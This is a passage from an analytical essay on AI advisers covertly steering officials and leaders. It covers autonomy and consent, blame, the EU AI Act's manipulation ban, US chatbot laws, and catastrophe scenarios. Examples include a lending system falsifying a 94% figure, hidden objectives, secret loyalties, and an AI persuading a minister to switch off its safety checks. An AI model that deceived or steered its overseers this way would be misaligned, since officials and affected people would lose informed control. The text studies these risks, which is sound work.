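One objection to benevolent steering is that it undermines people's autonomy, or control over their own decisions. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator who helps someone reach their own goal still denies them the freedom to decide whether and how to pursue it. Sarah Buss disputes the link between manipulation and lost autonomy. She argues that manipulation usually leaves the choice to the person, and that people might reasonably accept some of it, as they do in romance. The common reply that false information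 makes it harder for people to achieve what they want doesn't apply to the lending system, where the false figure helped them achieve it.

Autonomy may also be the wrong thing to emphasise for people who decide on behalf of others. A judge has discretion mainly for the sake of defendants and the public, so accountability matters more than the judge's personal freedom. The lending system leaves a false figure of 94% in the file. A supervisor who reviews the loan will check it against that figure, and an applicant who appeals may never learn the real estimate. Steering can therefore mislead everyone who is supposed to catch the manager's mistakes, even if the manager made no mistake.

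Benevolent steering also depends on the steerer having the right goal, which the lending example assumes. A system could treat the Virginia judges' leniency toward young defendants as a bias and correct for it, but that leniency probably reflected a moral view, which may be a good one. Asimov could give his Machines a good goal, but a court that buys software can't be sure the software has one. If the system corrects judges' decisions without their knowledge, they can't raise the objections that might have revealed a bad goal.

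Finally, people may find out that they are being steered, which can make honest advice less useful than it was before the steering began. The lending manager in effect takes the square root of the odds, and the system squares them in advance to compensate. Suppose the manager discovers this, and the system goes back to honest reports. The next applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, which is odds of 4. The manager assumes that the system has inflated the figure and takes the square root to undo this, then takes it again out of habit. The result is odds of 1.41, or 59%. Before the steering, the manager would have treated an honest 80% as 67%.

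Benevolent steering may sometimes be justified despite these objections. Most philosophers would allow an interrogator to manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But that interrogator has no gentler method, and the goal is hardly in doubt. An AI adviser that works with an official every day usually has time to explain its advice instead of manipulating the official.

### Disclosure and consent

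Steering often still influences people after it is disclosed, as it did when investors learned of the bank's interest. A more specific disclosure can stop the influence. If the lending system displayed the real 80% beside the reported 94%, the manager would presumably act on 67% again. The correction would keep working only if the manager agreed to it in advance without seeing each adjustment, much as some people set their watch five minutes fast. Even then, the manager might start to allow for the adjustments, as people do with a fast watch.

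Consent to steering has to be free and informed. Many medical ethicists hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, so an adviser can't obtain valid consent by manipulating someone into agreeing. A manager who lets software adjust their judgement on loans also can't consent for the applicants, and a judge who accepts a similar arrangement can't consent for the defendant. When an official's decisions bind others, permission to change how the official decides should come from whoever gave the official that power, and the people affected should be able to find out about it.

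### Who is responsible for a steered decision

Suppose the lending system pushes the manager into approving bad loans, and the borrowers go bankrupt. The manager signed the approvals and has to answer for them, but whether the manager is to blame depends mostly on what the manager knew and could have checked. Having no access to the real estimates is a good excuse. A manager has a poor excuse, though, if they knew that the software company earned a commission on every loan and never compared its reports with repayment records.

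The manager's negligence doesn't make the company less guilty, because both can be fully to blame for their own actions. What Xu and Dean call accountability laundering relies on people forgetting this and blaming only the person who signed.

In Frankfurt's case, nobody actually influences the person, so the case doesn't show how much successful manipulation reduces a person's responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers have studied that question for everyday manipulation.

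Procedures can also force an official to act, even one who has not been deceived. Joel Rudinow describes a man who pretends to be suicidal so that a police officer will take him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist realizes he is pretending, but hospital rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. An official who must refuse every applicant above a certain risk score is in a similar position. A system that controls the score therefore determines the decision, whatever the official believes, and much of the responsibility falls on whoever wrote the rule.

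If a system learned to manipulate without anyone intending it, the most useful question is whether its makers and users took reasonable precautions. European law takes roughly this approach.

### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI outright. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* break the ban into four tests, all of which a case must meet:

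1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, either to those people or to others.

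The rule can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission says that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate answers that use them highly. In principle, the rule could cover a chatbot that became sycophantic through users' ratings, as GPT-4o did. A provider is not in breach if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

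The third test raises the problem of what people would have done anyway. The Commission accepts sufficient indication, based partly on scientific knowledge, that the distortion is likely, and doesn't require proof that it has already happened. A randomised trial could therefore count as evidence against a product.

The test of harm includes harm to people other than the person being steered, such as families who lose payments because a system steered a benefits officer into wrongly cutting them off. The Commission considers how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is, and how vulnerable the victims are. A companion app that delays a user's departure by a minute or so would probably not do enough harm on any one occasion to meet the test, but the Commission also considers cumulative effects, including dependence.

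One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission places it outside the ban because the benefit to their health outweighs the temporary discomfort. So although the ban's stated purpose is partly to protect autonomy, a system can influence people below the level of awareness without breaking Article 5(1)(a), as long as it isn't likely to do them or anyone else significant harm.

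The lending system would probably not meet all four tests either, for the same reason. It deceives the manager, but the loans it gets approved are sound and harm nobody. If it used the same method to get ruinous loans approved, it might well meet all four.

The farming agent is harder to classify. The Commission says that lawful persuasion involves explaining a system's objectives, which the agent didn't do. But a lawyer for its provider could argue that giving people true arguments for a defensible option doesn't impair their ability to make an informed decision. Significant harm would also be difficult to prove when experts disagree about which option is better. The trial itself would be lawful because the Act exempts scientific research. An AI company whose commercial product secretly favored one reasonable option over another would have a fair chance of staying within Article 5(1)(a).

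Disclosure would make the bank's chatbot less likely to violate the ban but wouldn't rule out a violation, because the ban can also cover techniques that people notice but can't resist. Even if investors' losses were too small to count as significant, EU consumer law could still apply, because it has no such threshold. Under that law, even accurate information can be misleading if the way a company presents it distorts a customer's decision.

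The Act excludes AI used for national security, so the ban probably doesn't cover many of the systems that would advise ministers and commanders in a crisis.

### Enforcement and amendment

Breaching the ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The risk thresholds that AI companies set for themselves carry no such penalties. The Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. National authorities enforce the bans and can act on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a government department that steers its own staff might face no fine.

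No case under Article 5(1)(a) seems to have become public by early December 2026, and enforcement of the Act has so far focused on other problems. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission sent more than 30 AI providers its first formal requests for information, which covered safety, copyright and transparency. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes requests to those two companies after their agents gained access to other organisations' systems, and reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. On 4 December, the Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) reported that both companies were expected to face EU investigations over incidents in the summer.

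Lawmakers amended Article 5 in 2026 to ban AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The new bans, which took effect on 2 December, were not meant to deal with steering.

### The United States

The United States has relied on narrower laws. In a November 2025 essay, *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Martin Skladany called federal law on AI "essentially nonexistent". But several states regulate companion chatbots. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists laws in California, New York and Connecticut, and settlements in five wrongful-death cases.

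California's law lets people sue companies directly, without waiting for a regulator. That could make it more effective for its purpose than a broad European ban that nobody has visibly enforced. But the California law covers only companion chatbots, so it wouldn't apply to a policy assistant that steers a mayor. The European ban could, if the steering led to enough harm.

### Keeping human weaknesses out of training data

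Skladany wants lawmakers to stop AI systems from learning how to exploit people. He proposes "datarails", or legal limits on what developers can include in training data. These limits would exclude neuroscience and behavioural economics, including research on framing, anchoring, loss aversion and herd behaviour. He would allow exceptions for some medical and educational systems, which would be kept separate from other AI.

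Skladany mainly argues that controlling a model's outputs never ends, because people keep finding ways around the controls, whereas a developer can check a training set before using it. He also thinks manipulation can be too gradual to spot in any one reply. To enforce the limits on training data, companies would document what they had removed and submit random samples of their data, while governments and paid hackers would try to get the forbidden knowledge out of finished models.

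He anticipates the objection that a model might work out human weaknesses for itself, and replies that this is no reason to do nothing now. But models have already done this on a small scale. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained learned its tactics without any psychology texts, and the chatbots in the simulations by Williams and colleagues learned from approval ratings which users to exploit. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, argues that every general improvement in language and reasoning also makes AI better at influencing people.

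A model trained without any papers on loss aversion would still be trained on many advertisements that warn customers not to miss out. Removing the research from the training data would remove the names and explanations of these techniques but leave most of the examples.

Explicit knowledge of the techniques also seems to matter less than one might expect. Sabour and colleagues tested an AI adviser with a hidden objective, and giving it a list of manipulation tactics didn't reliably help it. In the *Science* study, the most persuasive models were those that made the most factual claims, which no filter on psychology would remove.

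The filter would be even less effective against advisers that adapt to a particular official. Xu and Dean's algorithm learns a manager's habits from past recommendations and decisions, which it collects while in use. A company could also put the banned research into a model's instructions after training, or let the model search the web.

The proposal also has a drawback, because the same research helps people defend themselves against steering. A model that didn't know about anchoring would be worse at warning a judge about it. Skladany's exceptions might not cover general assistants, which most people would ask for such help.

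A trial could still be worthwhile. A developer could train two otherwise identical models, one without the research, and compare how far each moves people toward a target and how well each helps them notice manipulation. For officials, restricting the records a system keeps about them would be more promising. An institution could let an adviser see the facts of each case but not the name or past decisions of the person who will decide it. The adviser could still argue persuasively, but it would have much more trouble learning that one manager treats 80% as if it were 67%.

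## Scenarios in which AI influence over leaders ends in catastrophe

Steering a loan manager can cost a bank money, which the bank will probably survive. Steering a president or a general could do damage that nobody can undo. The argument that AI influence over leaders could end in catastrophe needs five conditions to hold together:

1. Leaders rely on AI advice.
2. The advice serves an aim other than the leaders' own.
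3. The steering works on them.
4. Their decisions have large and irreversible effects.
5. Nobody corrects the error in time.

The chance of catastrophe by this path is the product of the chances of its five conditions, each given that the earlier ones hold. If each chance were 50%, the product would be about 3%. At 90% it would be about 59%, and at 10% it would be one in 100,000. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the result depends almost entirely on guesses. The conditions also affect one another, since a leader who relies heavily on an adviser is probably easier to steer and slower to notice a mistake.

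### Leaders who rely on AI

There is little evidence on how much governments rely on AI advice, and somewhat more on how much companies do. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), by the technology executive Tony Bader, describes a credit officer with a risk score and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Both still make the final decision, but the AI system has already ranked the options, filtered the evidence and set the default.

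A leader can depend on AI without using it. Suppose a civil servant has a chatbot summarize 400 pages, then uses the summary to write a minister a two-page brief on whether to close a border. If the chatbot left out the strongest argument against closing the border, the minister may never hear it.

This first condition is probably the easiest to meet, because AI advice is often good. A government that refused all of it might make more mistakes. In Anthropic's farming trial, the analysts who worked without the agent made more mistakes than those who used it.

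### Where another aim could come from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom was mainly concerned with an AI system's own aims. He argued that a system with almost any goal would benefit from staying in operation, keeping its goal and gaining resources. While it was too weak to get its way, it would have reason to co-operate, and it would turn against people only once they could no longer stop it. Bostrom counted social manipulation among the abilities that would make such a system powerful, partly because it could use this ability to get states to adopt a course of action. A system that could not seize computing power or switch off its own safety checks might persuade a minister to provide the computing power and have the checks switched off.

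People could also use AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could do this. Heads of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into AI systems that are hard to detect. Or a few senior people could keep exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at designing weapons, planning, hacking or persuasion.

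Much of this doesn't involve steering, since a general with an army of obedient machines doesn't need to persuade anyone. But if a system that advised a cabinet were secretly loyal to someone, that loyalty would be a hidden objective. Hidden instructions may be enough to create a simple one, as in the farming trial.

*Gradual disempowerment* is a slow, unintended loss of human influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could end in catastrophe even without any single dramatic advance in AI. Institutions serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and run offices. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Fewer officials may overrule AI each year, because a mistake is easier to excuse if they followed its advice.

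*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and spread across many AI systems, with no single defining event. In the pathway it describes, AI displaces workers until people can't afford basic necessities, so the harm comes through wages more than through advice. Nobody selects an output for the decision it will produce, so this kind of drift isn't steering in the strict sense. It could become steering if developers trained AI advisers on officials' approval, since the advisers might learn which arguments officials accept.

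*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is weak because a society in which millions of people had lost their jobs might stop building data centres as a result of elections, bankruptcies or riots. A defender of these scenarios could answer that no country would want to stop first.

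The three sources call for different safeguards:

| Source of the aim | Who would gain from a steered decision | What might reveal the aim |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Possibly no human at all | Tests of how the system behaves when it seems to be unobserved |
| A person in secret | That person and their allies | Audits of the system's training and instructions |
| No one | Whoever the institution's incentives happen to favour | Long-term comparisons with decisions made without AI |

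Human misuse of AI and an AI's pursuit of its own aims can also combine. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it to do most of the work, and might have few people left who could restrain it. If the AI had an aim of its own, that person would have removed most of the obstacles to the AI achieving it.

### When everyone consults the same model

Cabinets, courts and boards divide decisions among several people so that one person's mistake does less damage. This works only if the members make different mistakes. The World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) warns that companies using the same AI models may come to share blind spots.

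Suppose nine officials vote on a question with two options. Each matches their adviser's lean 86% of the time, the rate in the farming trial, and does so independently of the others. If all nine consult the same model, the chance that a majority matches its lean is

P(at least 5 of 9) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.86^k × 0.14^(9−k), for k from 5 to 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k officials from nine. The sum is about 0.996, so the model's lean wins 99.6% of the votes. Voting gives the model more control over the group than it has over any one official, because its lean loses only if at least five people depart from it on the same question.

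Suppose each official has a different adviser, and a separate coin toss decides each adviser's lean. Each official still matches their own adviser 86% of the time, but the leans tend to cancel out, and either option is equally likely to win. The table shows the results for intermediate cases, where some officials consult one model with a hidden aim and the others have advisers with random leans.

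| Officials who consult the model with a hidden aim | Chance that its lean wins the vote |
|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 50% |
| 1 of 9 | 60% |
| 3 of 9 | 79% |
| 5 of 9 | 92% |
| 9 of 9 | 99.6% |

A shared model would have considerable power even over officials who were much harder to influence. If each of nine officials independently voted for the option it leaned toward only 60% of the time, that option would still get a majority in 73% of votes.

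This example illustrates how votes add up and does not forecast how any government would behave. Unlike many of the analysts in the farming trial, ministers often have strong opinions beforehand, and many of their decisions include a plainly bad option. They also talk to one another, so their votes aren't independent. One sceptic might change the others' minds, or all nine might take their agreement as confirmation even though a single model produced it.

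Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments reduce this danger by buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers. But products from different companies may have the same bias, because developers train their models on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's outputs. A government could test for this by giving the systems the same decisions and counting how often they favour the same option.

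### Why leaders may be hard to steer

A president who takes advice from an AI also hears from intelligence agencies, party colleagues, foreign governments, journalists and the opposition. All of them have reasons to point out bad advice, and some would gain a great deal from exposing a secretly controlled AI.

Rivals are probably leaders' best protection against AI influence, but they can help only if they see the evidence and have time to respond. Journalists and opposition politicians are usually excluded from decisions about military strikes, and the staff who take part may have used the same model as the leader. If a head of government replaced staff with loyal AI systems, as Davidson and colleagues fear, there would be no rivals left among the staff.

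No conversation is likely to change a president's wish to stay in office or a general's wish to avoid losing a war, but an adviser can change their beliefs about how to achieve those goals. Leaders' fixed interests therefore protect them less than they seem to. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the investors who chose the worse fund on a chatbot's advice presumably still wanted more money. Similarly, a president who badly wants to avoid a war might order an attack after seeing convincing evidence that the enemy was about to strike first.

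Some experiments have found small effects, as in Velez and colleagues' eight-week trial of covert persuasion, or effects that faded by more than half within a month. These results count against scenarios in which a chatbot slowly converts a leader to a new ideology. They matter less for a crisis, when a leader may decide within hours of hearing the chatbot's advice.

A decision to go to war is also hard to predict. The steering systems built by Dezfouli and colleagues and by Xu and Dean learn from records of similar choices, but a leader may face a given crisis only once.

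However, an adviser can influence people without predicting what they will do, as the agent in the farming trial did. It can also spread its influence over many small choices, such as which reports to summarise first, or try again when an attempt fails. Even a modest chance of detection would considerably reduce the chance that repeated attempts succeed. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and nobody noticed the failures, the adviser would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If each failure had a 20% chance of exposing the adviser and ending its attempts, its chance of ever succeeding would be only 36%, however often it tried.

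### Errors that nobody can undo

Most bad decisions leave time for correction, as when a government repeals a tax. The exceptions include a nuclear launch and decisions that remove the people or procedures that would correct later mistakes. If an AI adviser steered a leader into cancelling elections, for example, voters might be unable to punish that leader.

A catastrophe could develop gradually, without any single irreversible decision. An agency might let AI draft its assessments, then rank its options, then approve routine cases. It could reverse each step at first, but after fifteen years it might have no staff who knew how to do the work.

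*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having a human overseer doesn't guarantee reliable oversight. Companies and regulators tell users to check an AI agent's work, but the agents come with almost none of the tools they need to do so. Long use of automation can also weaken the skills that checking requires. The paper recommends that developers design agents that support critical judgement, and that employers adopt procedures that maintain people's skills.

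Governments can also help correct one another's errors. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). If an AI system gave one side a false warning of attack, the other could use such a channel to deny it. But the leader who received the warning would have to believe the denial, and an AI system steering that leader toward war could have already told them that the enemy would lie.

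### How companies and regulators classify the risk

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework for severe risks. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. The manipulation level covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) called this level "exploratory" in March 2026, when it described the study by Akbulut and colleagues.

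Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, the latest version as of July 2026, also includes the manipulation level. Google tests a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. If the model reaches this level, Google may release it only after judging that precautions have made the remaining risk acceptable. Google can consider other companies' models when making that judgement. If similarly capable models are already public and have few safeguards, Google is likely to consider the added risk low.

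Google's Frontier Safety Framework classifies harmful manipulation as misuse. That category covers a person who secretly uses a model to influence a minister, but not a model with its own aim or an institution that drifts toward AI judgement. The framework deals with misaligned models separately, and its levels for them concern stealth and the automation of AI research. The requirement to make the risk acceptable also applies only to external release, although Davidson and colleagues also worry about senior staff who use an unreleased model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the document, calls it an improvement overall but criticises its continued reliance on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

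OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the list to three categories and dropped persuasion. By then its recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

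Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects more strongly, pointing out that persuasion isn't even among the "research categories" OpenAI created for possible severe risks that don't yet qualify for tracking.

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from its tests that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the April 2025 framework, no persuasion test result would lead to a similar conclusion. A ban on lobbying with ChatGPT also wouldn't stop a minister from asking it for advice, or measure how much that advice could change the minister's decision.

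Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation, explicitly including the targeting of high-stakes decision-makers, among four risks that signatories developing the most advanced models must assess. Google and OpenAI have signed, so OpenAI has agreed to assess a risk that its own framework stopped tracking. The Act's ban on manipulative AI applies to particular systems and uses, while the code requires developers to look for dangerous abilities in the underlying model.

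An assessment under the code may still be inadequate. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, based its template for company safety frameworks mainly on the code's safety chapter, but it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which many experts review the evidence for governments, also places influence and manipulation under malicious use, according to IISD, a policy institute. The report discusses risks to human autonomy separately, among the broader effects of widespread AI use. It warns that acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, and that waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Conclusive data on whether AI is steering leaders might arrive only after a disaster.

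### Statements that humans must stay in control

China, the United States and Britain all made statements about human control of AI in November 2026. At talks in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Xi Jinping told President Donald Trump that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation.

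The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower agreement, saying that both leaders wanted a human involved before either country launched a major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By 28 November, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

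A rule that a human must approve every major operation would give some protection. A faulty program couldn't start a war by itself, an officer would have a chance to object, and somebody would be accountable for the order. But the rule does little to prevent an AI system from steering the human into approving an operation.

Suppose a military AI system recommends unjustified strikes, and a commander with independent reports would approve 2% of them. Requiring the commander's approval would then prevent 49 out of 50. If the system also writes the reports and has learned what convinces this commander, the approval rate might rise to 50%. The approval requirement would then prevent only half the strikes, even though a human still made every final decision.

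In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. His judgement was a valuable check because the faulty system had no model of how he reasoned. A system that had such a model and was trying to convince him could have reported hundreds of missiles.

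In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact, with four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others are openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. A leader who can't tell that an AI adviser is steering them doesn't have the control that the first guardrail describes, even if they approve every order.

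The heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham in a letter of 29 November that there was no known way to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Until one is found, a commander needs at least one source of information that the AI adviser can't alter, and enough time to consult it.

The agreement Bessent described also leaves out decisions not to act. An AI adviser could persuade a commander to ignore a genuine warning or a government to delay a safety measure, and there would be no military operation for a human to approve.
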